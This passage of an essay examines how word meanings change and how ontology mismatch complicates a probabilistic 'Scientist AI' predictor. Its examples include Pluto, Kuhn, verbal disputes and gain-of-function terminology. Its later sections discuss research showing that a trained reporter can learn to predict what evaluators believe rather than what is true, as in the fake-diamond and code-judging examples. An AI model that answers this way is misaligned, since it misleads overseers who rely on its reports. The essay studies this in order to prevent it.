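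The best evidence that the word changed is an earlier draft of the definition from the same meeting. That draft, described in *The Final IAU Resolution on the definition of 'planet' ready for voting* (2006), would have kept Pluto and added Ceres, Charon and the body now called Eris, making twelve planets. If the members had passed it, the textbooks of 2010 would have called Pluto a planet based on the same observations.

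A good model should therefore conclude that the word's meaning changed, but it still has only one variable for the string. As with the drug sentence, both readings share that variable, and the one with more records tends to determine its meaning, even if it is out of date. With enough old astronomy books in its data, the Predictor could answer a student in 2026 that Pluto is almost certainly a planet. Bengio and colleagues allow some variables to be constant, with no separate versions for different times. "Pluto is a planet" could easily be treated as constant because Pluto itself hardly changes, even though the meaning of "planet" has changed.

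### Dating the word

"Pluto was a planet in 1990" is ambiguous even though it includes a date. It is false if it means that Pluto in 1990 met today's definition, and true if it means that Pluto was a planet in the 1990 sense of the word. Unlike the Montreal sentence, which needs a date for the rain, the Pluto sentence needs a date for the meaning of "planet". A variable $v_{s,t,u}$ could include both dates, with $t$ for the time the sentence describes and $u$ for the time whose usage it follows. The variable for 1990 usage can then be 1 and the one for 2010 usage 0, so both groups of sources can be right.

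This repair gives each year's usage its own variable, which splits up the evidence. Suppose a dataset has one record a year for 30 years, and each record favors some claim by half a bit. Together the records favor the claim by 15 bits, or odds of about 33,000 to 1. After the split, each variable gets only half a bit, or about 1.4 to 1. If the word's meaning never changed, this loss of evidence brings no benefit.

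A compromise is to link the variables for neighboring years. Suppose the chance that a word's meaning changes enough in any one year to reverse the claim is 0.001. Then the probability is 0.97 that the claim has the same truth value in today's sense as in the sense of 30 years ago. Records from that time are still evidence about today's claim, but no number of them alone can raise its odds above 0.97/0.03, or about 32 to 1.

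A redefinition with a known date needs only two variables, and users can name the definition instead of the year. The year in which someone wrote "planet" is only evidence of which sense they meant, because not everyone adopted the new definition. The IAU (2006) describes its resolutions as non-binding. In October 2006 the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) answered "Definitely no" to the question of whether all planetary scientists agreed. ntv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) reports that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wanted to restore Pluto's status as a planet.

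Another way to use evidence from both before and after 2006 is to ask about Pluto in words whose meaning didn't change. Measurements from both periods bear on "Pluto is nearly round". They also bear on "Pluto has cleared the neighborhood around its orbit", but that statement is vague. In National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), the planetary scientist Ravi Kumar Kopparapu points out that "Not even Earth or Jupiter have cleared their orbits", since asteroids share both orbits. The 2006 definition also requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so read literally, it excludes the roughly 6,000 known worlds around other stars. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for those in 2018.

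### When the whole theory changes

After a scientific revolution, too few words may keep their old meanings for us to ask the question. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn called successive theories "incommensurable" when no language exists into which both can be fully translated. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he argues that this happens because words get their meanings in groups. Physics students learn Newton's "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from examples and from the laws that connect them, so a change in the laws affects the meanings of all three.

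Specifying the date of a single word's meaning would then not be enough. Some of Copernicus's critics thought it mad to say that the Earth moves, and Kuhn explained this by saying that part of what they meant by "earth" was a fixed position. Using "planet" in Copernicus's sense and "earth" in theirs would mix parts of two systems and produce a sentence that neither side would have used.

Kuhn thought a historian could understand an old theory by learning its vocabulary, much as one learns a foreign language, but had to keep that vocabulary apart from the modern one, just as philosophers keep "grue" apart from "green". The Predictor could do the same by giving each vocabulary its own set of variables. Ptolemy's records would then be evidence about Copernicus's claims only through things both could describe, such as the position of a light in the night sky.

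Putnam's account of reference would lose much less evidence. On this account, samples of water fix what the word refers to, so scientists can revise everything they believe about water and still be talking about the same thing. Records from 1750 and 2026 could then share a variable. Sankey (2000) explains how philosophers used this account to answer Kuhn. Kuhn replied that H₂O includes ice and steam, whereas chemists in 1750 considered liquidity essential to water. Many of them would have denied that the ice on a pond is water, but someone who defines water as H₂O has to accept that it is.

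Sankey describes further difficulties. If the first samples fix a word's reference permanently, that reference can never change, but it apparently sometimes has in the history of science. Pointing at a sample also doesn't settle which kind the word names. A traveler who names a catlike animal on Mars might be naming its species, its sex or its stage of growth. If chemists had introduced "phlogiston" as a name for whatever causes fire, the word would refer to oxygen, though it seems more natural to say that phlogiston doesn't exist.

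Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, offers a way to tell which words are at risk of changing their reference. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. We conclude that there are ten coins because the number must be whole. Similarly, a word can keep its reference through a lot of theoretical error if nothing else nearby fits it better. "Gold" is an example, and even Kuhn accepted that it has picked out much the same samples throughout its history. "Planet" is less secure because astronomers had definitions available that gave eight planets or twelve. The Predictor can probably pool old and new records about gold fairly safely, but it should be more careful with records about planets.

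### "Mass" and "phlogiston"

Newton's "mass" is a difficult case because it has two close candidates. Relativistic mass equals rest mass multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $v$ is the object's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 km/s, the two differ by five parts in a billion, so nobody in Newton's time could have measured the difference. Newtonians held that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. They also held that momentum is mass times velocity, which for fast objects is true only of relativistic mass.

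Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that no fact settles which of Einstein's two quantities Newtonians referred to by "mass". In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word was "partially referring" to both. Much as in supervaluationism, a Newtonian sentence then has a truth value only if that value is the same for both quantities. This would let the Predictor use Newtonian records about slow objects without choosing between the two. For a particle near the speed of light, an answer of 0.5 might reflect the word's unsettled reference rather than doubt about physics. Kuhn went further and denied that Newton's word referred to either of Einstein's quantities. On his view, the Predictor could not pool even the records about slow objects so simply.

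Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that a term's reference can vary between one author's uses of it. Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things release phlogiston, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". On Kitcher's account, Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described breathing the gas he had collected, but to nothing when he meant whatever is left when phlogiston is removed from air, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Adding a date to the term wouldn't settle its reference, since Priestley could use it both ways on the same day. Contextualization would have to specify the reference separately for each passage.

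Some of Priestley's claims about dephlogisticated air report good observations, which we would discard if we took the simpler approach of treating all his claims about it as false. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) concludes that phlogiston theory got some of the world's causal structure right, and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring to real things.

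### Detecting drift

No one could date every word by hand, so software would have to find the words that changed. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky developed a method for this in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016). It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. Researchers compute vectors separately for each period, line them up, and measure how far each word's vector has moved.

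Hamilton and colleagues applied this to six collections of text covering four languages and two centuries, and proposed two laws: frequent words change more slowly, and among equally frequent words, those with more senses change faster. If these laws hold, the Predictor should be most careful with rare words that have several senses. However, the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) reports that later work questioned some of the proposed laws and describes the debate as open.

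The competition SemEval-2020 Task 1 gave researchers a common test for methods that detect whether words gained or lost senses between two periods and measure how much their meanings changed. It is still the most popular test, according to *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026). *HALTT* (2026), which deals with hateful language, criticizes researchers for rarely evaluating such methods on words that people start or stop using to attack others.

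A method could do well on such a test and still miss the 2006 change in the meaning of "planet". The word appears near "orbit" and "star" as often as before, so its vector may have barely moved that year, even though "Pluto is a planet" went from true to false. The discovery of thousands of planets around other stars probably moved the vector more. Vectors measure changes in the words that appear near a word, but the Predictor has to account for which sentences changed their truth value.

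Newer methods compute a vector for each occurrence of a word, or have a language model write a definition of each use and compare the definitions. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that models similar to BERT, a 2018 design, still detected change better than ChatGPT did when simply asked, especially for subtle changes over short periods. In *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026), Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues present a method that tracks which words a word is grammatically linked to, and it outperformed a number of vector methods.

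*The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) tested models on ten words with slang senses, including "salty" and "brownie", in three periods. In the second period, a classifier that used short sequences of words and letters averaged 87%, compared with 77% for BERT-large and 40% for a model that had no labelled examples. Scores for single words often jump between 33%, 50% and 100%, which suggests that each word had only a few examples, so the ranking may change on a larger test. These results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

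### After the training data ends

Even a perfect detector of changes in meaning would find only those already in the data. A Predictor trained on text up to 2005 and asked in 2010 whether Pluto is a planet would give a probability near 1. Its training data would contain all the facts it needed about Pluto, but not the later change in the meaning of "planet". More records from before 2005 would only push the probability closer to 1. Bengio and colleagues add new records only in a later training run, so the gap between the training data and current usage grows until then.

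Their requirement that future variables share causal mechanisms with past ones doesn't close this gap. They justify it by the constancy of natural laws, which don't stop the IAU from redefining a word. But the Predictor could forecast how a word will be used, just as it forecasts other things. Suppose it gives a 3% chance that the IAU will readmit Pluto by 2030. If "planet" means whatever the IAU says in 2030, the probability that Pluto is a planet should be 0.03. If the user adds "by the IAU's 2006 definition", the probability should stay close to 0 whatever the IAU does. Code around the Predictor could add such definitions automatically, but only for words that have an agreed one.

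New discoveries can also raise questions that past usage never settled. In July 2026 astronomers reported a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass. The brown dwarf orbits a star. According to National Geographic, astronomers weren't sure whether to call the gaseous world a planet, a moon or something else.

AI-written text could affect usage as well. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues found that words such as "delves" suddenly became much more common in biomedical abstracts after the release of ChatGPT. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favors also became more common in recorded talks and podcasts, so people seem to pick them up in speech. Both studies measured how often people use certain words. "Delve" still means what it did, and neither study shows that any other word has changed its meaning.

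AI-written text might slow changes in meaning, or hide them. A chatbot trained on text up to 2025 tends to use words as people did then. If it writes a large share of the text from 2028, a Predictor trained on that text could mistake the older usage for the current one. Communication acts include their source, so the Predictor could learn to discount a chatbot's text as evidence of how people now speak. But this only works if the chatbot is listed as the source, and people often publish AI-written text under their own names.

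## Disagreements about words mistaken for disagreements about facts

People in the same conversation can also use a word differently without noticing. The philosopher William James described a group arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel is on a tree trunk, and as the man walks around the tree, it moves too, keeping the trunk between them. James answered that it depends on what they mean by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if they mean being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if they mean passing behind it, because its belly always faces him.

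*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in it. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. For example, a dispute over "The man went round the squirrel" is verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what "went round" means, but factual if they agree that he went round an animal and disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse.

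Chalmers's definition also covers people who mean to use a word as everyone else does. If everyone else uses "go round" in only one of James's senses, both parties express the same proposition and one of them is wrong. But the mistake is about English, since both know exactly how the man and the squirrel moved.

The philosopher Carrie Jenkins calls a dispute merely verbal if the parties don't disagree about its subject matter but sincerely seem to, only because they use some piece of language differently. In *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, Miller (2022) objects that this definition gives no way to identify the subject matter. In his example, Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan insists it was 69.8%. Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan the Hawaiian one, and both figures are right. Miller therefore asks whether both people already accept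 both claims but don't recognize which one the other is making.

### Removing the disputed word

Chalmers proposes a test for verbal disputes that works without defining the disputed word. The parties stop using the word and look for another sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of their dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly factual. Otherwise, it was probably verbal.

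Chalmers gives the example of a dispute over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", people would still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute once they can't use the word "planet". They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers doesn't count this as part of the dispute, because it affects their view of Pluto only through their views on how people should use "planet".

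Sometimes the new sentence contains another disputed word, and the parties have to repeat the test. The test can also fail because the language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English and happens only with words for especially basic concepts. More commonly, people may overlook a sentence they disagree about, so finding one is stronger evidence of a real disagreement than failing to find one is of a verbal disagreement.

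The Predictor could run a version of this test, because it can estimate what people would say as well as what is true. The Explainer would propose sentences that avoid the disputed word, and the Predictor would estimate whether each source would assert them. If two sources would probably agree on all these sentences, their dispute is probably verbal. This works only for sources with enough other records to show what they think.

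### Disputes about how to use a word

Some disputes about words are worth having. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have both tasted a chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about the taste, but cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so the choice of word affects whether they add more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in competing ways to argue for how others should use it.

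A more serious example is whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker uses the United Nations definition, which counts severe physical or mental suffering as torture if it is inflicted to punish someone or get information. The other uses a former U.S. Justice Department definition, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Each could be right by their own definition, but the second speaker also implies that the narrower definition is the appropriate one for deciding how to treat prisoners.

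The Predictor could estimate whether waterboarding meets each definition of "torture". Which definition the law should use is more like the question of whether red is the best color than a question about rain in Montreal. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that negotiations over how to use a word are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. If she is right, people could settle how to use "torture" and still disagree about what interrogators may do. So a system that finds two speakers using different definitions shouldn't conclude that they agree about everything else.

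### Two honest sources and one variable

Suppose two sources classify research projects, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. One writes that a project was "gain-of-function research", and the other writes that it wasn't. If they share one meaning, exactly one of them is right, and the probability of the two records is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Now suppose they use two senses, and the project satisfies only the sense used by the source that said yes. Then both are right, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Three independent disputes of this kind favor two senses by

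$$\left(\frac{0.81}{0.09}\right)^3 = 9^3 = 729$$

to 1, before any penalty for the extra sense.

The penalty for adding a second sense could easily cancel this 729 to 1 advantage, which is only about 9.5 bits. If the second sense takes 100 bits to describe, two senses become the better explanation only after 32 such disputes. The calculation also assumes that the model has information about which senses each project satisfies, perhaps from descriptions of the experiments. If the model instead gives all four combinations equal probability, the records in each dispute have a probability of 0.25 under two senses, and three disputes favor two senses by only about 21 to 1.

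Some disagreement is also normal between sources that use a word the same way. Two sources that are each right 90% of the time disagree about 18% of projects, so three disputes among 17 projects are unsurprising. But people tend to write about disputes more than about agreements, so the dataset might include those three projects and few of the other 14. The direction of the disputes can help distinguish a difference in definition from random error. If one source uses a broader definition, it should be the one saying yes in every dispute, whereas three disputes caused by random errors would all go the same way only a quarter of the time.

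A model with one variable for the sentence can't treat both sources as right. If it has no other reason to favor either source, the yes and the no cancel out, and the probability stays at its starting value, for example 0.5. A user would take this as doubt about what happened in the laboratory, even if both sources describe the experiments identically.

If most other records use the broad sense, the model will instead treat the source that said yes as correct and lower its estimate of the other source's reliability. Suppose the other source's record amounts to nine correct claims out of ten. Three more apparent errors make it nine out of thirteen, or 69%. If this source later reports that nobody at the laboratory fell ill, and there is no other evidence, the model will give the report a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.9. A better model would estimate separately how well a source knows the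 facts and how closely it follows common usage.

The opposite mistake is to explain away a real disagreement. Suppose one source says a laboratory had an accident and another denies it. A model could treat both as right by inventing a second sense of "accident", and so excuse a cover-up. The prior gives some protection, because explaining one dispute this way saves only about 3.2 bits, and most new senses take more than that to describe. But once a word has two established senses, the model needs only about one bit per source to specify which sense that source uses. A false denial is therefore easiest to excuse when it contains a word that people already use in two ways. Restating the question without the word helps, because the two sources would presumably still disagree about whether anyone dropped a vial.

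### The public dispute over gain-of-function research

"Gain-of-function research" has broader and narrower uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), "gain of function" refers to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, but U.S. policy focused on research with altered or enhanced pathogens. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that virologists apply the term to a broad range of experiments, many of them low-risk.

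The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a study of bat coronaviruses through EcoHealth Alliance, which worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that NIH "has not ever and does not now fund gain-of-function research" at the Wuhan institute. In May 2024 a member of Congress asked Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, whether NIH had funded such research there. He replied, "It depends on your definition of gain-of-function research", and said that in the generic sense it had. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, a release from the committee's majority, presents this as a direct contradiction of Fauci's testimony.

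If the sentence has only one variable, one of the two officials said something false, but if it has two, both could have been right. Tabak described the generic kind as unregulated work that many laboratories do. According to a shorter Congressional Research Service brief (2025), NIH also reportedly concluded that the EcoHealth project met neither the criteria of a 2014 funding pause nor those of a 2017 review policy.

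This doesn't establish that Fauci was right in the narrow sense, because others argued that the project should have fallen under both policies. The 2014 criteria depended on whether researchers could reasonably anticipate that an experiment would make certain viruses more dangerous. People who accept that definition can still disagree about what the researchers should have expected, so at least part of the dispute isn't about which definition to use.

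Other parts of the dispute don't involve the term at all. A House subcommittee found that Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, had omitted a material fact about his access to unanalyzed virus samples in Wuhan while trying to get his grant reinstated. The opening statement at Tabak's hearing, according to a transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives, called oversight of grants crucial "regardless of anyone's operative definition". In another House hearing transcript, the subcommittee accuses Daszak of "shifting definitions" to maintain that EcoHealth never did gain-of-function research. If that is true, he chose the narrow sense afterwards as a defense. A model could check this by looking at how he used the term before anyone questioned the project.

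The dispute is also partly a metalinguistic negotiation, because the label now affects which projects get money. In July 2026 the government stopped funding what it calls "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording could complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall had already called "gain of function" a "terrible, terrible term" in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024).

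Someone who asks the Predictor whether NIH funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan would learn more by asking several narrower questions. Did the experiments produce viruses that made mice sicker than the original virus did? Could the researchers have expected this? Did the project meet the 2014 criteria?

### Differing definitions among annotators and fact-checkers

Developers usually test automated fact-checkers against an answer key and count every mismatch as a factual error. In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) looked for mismatches that came from differing definitions instead. In July 2024 they gave nine models the same 250 facts from the database Wikidata, along with related Wikipedia summaries. The models rejected a fact 554 times, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, attributed 219 of these rejections (40%) to a disagreement about meaning.

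In one case, a model denied that chocolate is made from sugar because sugar isn't a primary ingredient, while accepting that people add sugar to make sweet chocolate. This dispute is mostly about what "made from" means, so a definition of the phrase might have helped the model, while more facts wouldn't have.

The 40% figure is uncertain because nobody checked the judge's decisions and the judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the nine models. Allen and Groth acknowledge that some apparent disputes about meaning may be hallucinations or misread context. They planned to ask human annotators who reject a statement whether they dispute the facts or the meaning of a term. Their experiment doesn't show whether models can apply Chalmers's test, because the judge classified each model's stated reasons without removing the disputed word.

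When annotators or models disagree, it can be hard to tell whether they are using different definitions or are just unreliable. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) studied models' judgments about what an automated checker can verify, and considers the objection that the categories are ambiguous and human annotators would disagree about them too. It replies that ambiguity should have made the models uncertain about the same cases. Instead, they confidently gave opposite answers, and the same model reversed its answer when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. The reversals are good evidence of unreliability, but the confident contradictions are weaker evidence, because people with different definitions also contradict each other confidently. The paper concedes that some cases are borderline and that reasonable annotators would split on them.

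A shared word can also hide a disagreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch". The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system. To find such cases, a model writes multiple-choice questions about a conversation, and each participant answers them separately. In 18 real meetings, this revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. The count includes differences over goals, assumptions and plans as well as over the meaning of words.

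GPT-5.4, the best existing model, scored 49.5% on artificial conversations with known hidden disagreements, using a measure that penalizes both missed disagreements and useless questions. It scored 32.2% when only asked to list the disagreements. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to private context that never appears in the conversation. The Predictor would face the same difficulty with written records, and it can't question most of the people who wrote them. If two sources say yes but mean different things, the Predictor may count them as independent support for one claim.

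One possible remedy is to add detail to each claim before comparing it with others. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) presents Lara, a formal language that encodes a scientific conclusion with the systems compared, the metric and the experimental setting. Two conclusions conflict only if these details all match. If only the settings differ, both conclusions stand, and Lara calls for an experiment that compares the systems in the same setting.

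Contextualization could similarly attach a definition to each claim about gain-of-function research. Tabak's yes under the generic definition would then not conflict with a no under the 2014 criteria. NIH and its critics would still disagree about whether the project met those criteria. But sources often don't state which definition they use, and a wrong guess could hide a real conflict or create a false one.

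## When the model's concepts do not match human words

A definition explains a word with other words, so adding a definition to a claim helps only if the model has concepts that match those other words. But a model could predict the world well using concepts that have no simple counterpart in English.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, called this problem ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties into which a model divides the world. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People think about the vault in terms of diamonds and robbers, but the predictor that forecasts the video best may have no variable for either. Someone then has to work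 out which of the predictor's features amount to a diamond being in the room. ARC, the research group that published the report, describes learning this kind of mapping between a model's features and human concepts as the core difficulty.

The mapping can be easy. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the reporter can find the diamond by checking every point. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers harder cases, such as a model that forecasts society from principles that never mention individual people. The paper's main concern is messy mismatches, in which the model's features aren't recognizable as concepts.

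*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a forerunner of the report, describes the intended translation as a function from states of the AI's model to states of the human's. Such a function usually loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, the function might reduce all the detail about bacteria to "Alice is sick". The post tentatively concludes that this loss isn't a fundamental problem, because events we can't understand matter only if they have consequences we can understand. That conclusion is reasonable if the system translates those consequences correctly, but sometimes a human concept has no single correct translation.

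### Which of two distant events came first

Before 1905 nearly everyone assumed that for any two events, either one happens first or they happen at the same time. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that for events far enough apart, the order depends on the motion of whoever measures it.

Suppose a server fails in Montreal (event A) and a rover fails on Mars (event B), ten light-minutes away, while the Earth is moving toward Mars at about 30 km/s. Let $\Delta t$ be the time from A to B in a frame of reference where the Sun is at rest, and $\Delta x$ the distance from A to B. In a frame that moves with the Earth at speed $v$, the time from A to B is

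$$\Delta t' = \frac{\Delta t - v\,\Delta x/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. With these numbers, $v\,\Delta x/c^2$ is 0.06 seconds. If the rover fails 0.03 seconds after the server in the Sun's frame, it therefore fails 0.03 seconds before the server in the Earth's frame. Relativity treats both frames as equally good.

All reference frames agree on the order of two events if light could have traveled from one to the other. Light crosses a ten-meter vault in about 33 nanoseconds, so "The alarm rang before the diamond disappeared" is unambiguous in practice.

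Now someone asks the Predictor whether the server failed before the rover, and the data determine both times exactly. The answer should be near 1 if "before" refers to the Sun's frame and near 0 if it refers to the Earth's. Convention doesn't settle which frame to use, since clocks in Montreal follow a time scale tied to the Earth, while astronomers usually calculate planetary orbits in one tied to the Solar System's center of mass. Averaging the two answers gives 0.5, but only because we chose two frames and gave them equal weight. There are infinitely many other frames, and no probability distribution treats them all alike.

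The Predictor could instead take "before" to mean "earlier in every frame". It would then give a probability near 0 to each of the claims that the server failed first, that the rover failed first, and that they failed together. But people who use the word "before" assume that one of the three must be true. The code around the Predictor could also return "noprediction", on the grounds that the sentence isn't determinate, but a Predictor trained on the records of 1900 would give the code no reason to do so.

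All these answers fit the physics but take "before" to mean different things. Usage provides little guidance, because people have almost always written the word about events whose order is the same in every frame. A user who has never heard of relativity also has no frame in mind, unlike someone who forgets to name a time zone but usually means a particular one. Because the sentence has only one variable in Scientist AI, the Predictor would choose one of these meanings without telling the user.

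Christiano, Cotra and Xu mostly set such border cases aside to focus on clearly wrong answers, but they discuss a few. Suppose someone who believes that miasma, or bad air, causes flu asks a model that explains flu by viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten people fell ill. Christiano, Cotra and Xu would want the model to answer yes, because something real at the party caused the pattern of illness that the person attributes to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the answer should be no.

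This suggests translating a human concept into whatever plays the same role in explanations. People often use "before" to reason about causes, which come before their effects, and this favors the translation "earlier in every frame". But someone drawing up a timeline of the two failures needs a single order, so even this rule doesn't always give a unique translation.

### Honest answers under the wrong interpretation

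Even if the designers could guarantee that the reporter always states accurately what the predictor represents, the reporter would still need a dictionary linking English words to the predictor's features. It would learn this dictionary in training, where the trainers can judge a dictionary only by whether their own answers are true under it.

Suppose the trainers label 1,000 videos, and a fake diamond fools them in 10. If the dictionary links "the diamond is in the room" to the diamond itself, the reporter's answers match the labels in 990 videos. If it links the sentence to a picture of a diamond on the camera, they match in all 1,000, so training favors the second dictionary. That dictionary gives the user's question the wrong meaning, so the reporter accurately reports what the predictor represents about the camera image instead of the diamond.

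If the trainers had made no mistakes, the two dictionaries would have fit their answers equally well, and stranger dictionaries could fit them too. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to construct one. A large network has so many features that training might find a suitable interpretation for almost any consistent set of answers, much as Lewis's reshuffled objects keep every sentence's truth value. The trainers therefore need both correct answers and evidence about what the predictor's features represent, perhaps from people who study the inside of the network.

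Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem because most of its data are communication acts, and the claims inside them don't have to be true. But its factual observations must be true, so if contextualization recorded the camera's picture as a measurement that the diamond was in the room, the Predictor would be under the same pressure to reinterpret the sentence.

### An impossibility theorem that assumes clear questions

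*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about an AI rewarded for giving answers that match an evaluator's best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's guesses instead of reporting its own best estimate.

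One of their examples is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI could learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data include no such code.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. But their theorem requires that training favor neither of the two kinds of system, and Bengio and colleagues rely on a preference for short explanations to choose between them in such cases. Bengio and colleagues also use a posterior as the training target, rather than an evaluator's guess. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on how well those two features work in practice.

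The theorem also assumes that the AI has understood the question. Friedl and colleagues assume that every variable has a unique name, that a question consists of one of these names, and that the AI's model contains the same variables as the real environment. They acknowledge that these assumptions exclude ontology mismatch.

Their weather example shows how much these assumptions matter. In it, an AI reads a station's measurements and answers a question about sunshine, which the station doesn't measure. If "sunshine" names one variable in the AI's model, the honest answer is that variable's most probable value given the measurements. But if the model contains only the intensity of light at each wavelength, their definition of honesty doesn't apply until someone decides which intensities count as sunshine. This problem would remain even for a training method to which the theorem didn't apply.

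### Carrying concepts into a new model

An AI system with a goal can face a similar problem when its model of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and gives the example of a system that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the system switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer be well defined.

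De Blanc proposes a function $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second function that goes the other way. A computer searches for the pair of functions that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions. If $U$ scores the states of the old model, then $U \circ \phi$ scores the states of the new one.

De Blanc tested this on a system whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The system first models the corridor as having four positions, then discovers that it has five. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, so the goal carries over. The new middle position corresponds to the second old position with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496.

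The same function could translate questions. If someone who thinks there are four positions asks whether the system is in the second one, and it is in the middle of the five, the answer is 0.503. That number comes entirely from the translation, since the system's location is certain and the question was clear to the person who asked it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies. It also requires both models in full, and nobody has written down the human one.

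Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, whose models make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model has a hidden variable $\Lambda$ that satisfies a condition called mediation, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know its value:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

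A hidden variable satisfies redundancy if either part of the world alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. If it satisfies both conditions, Wentworth and Lorell call it a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant portions are independent once the temperature is known.

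They prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is a natural latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ both contain its value. Everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to go through Bob's variable, so his must contain that value too. For the other direction, suppose the guarantee holds. Bob could use $X_1$ as his mediating variable, since it trivially accounts for whatever it shares with $X_2$, and he could use $X_2$ for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

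The first half of this proof needs only redundancy on Alice's side, so it is useful for human words. Suppose two rain gauges, one in the north of Montreal and one in the south, each show whether it rained. Any hidden variable in the Predictor that accounts for everything the gauges have in common must also determine whether it rained, however strange the variable is in other ways. The result still holds approximately when the gauges are imperfect. If each gauge leaves 0.05 bits of doubt about rain, such a variable leaves at most 0.1 bits, which is about the doubt that remains when someone is 98.7% sure.

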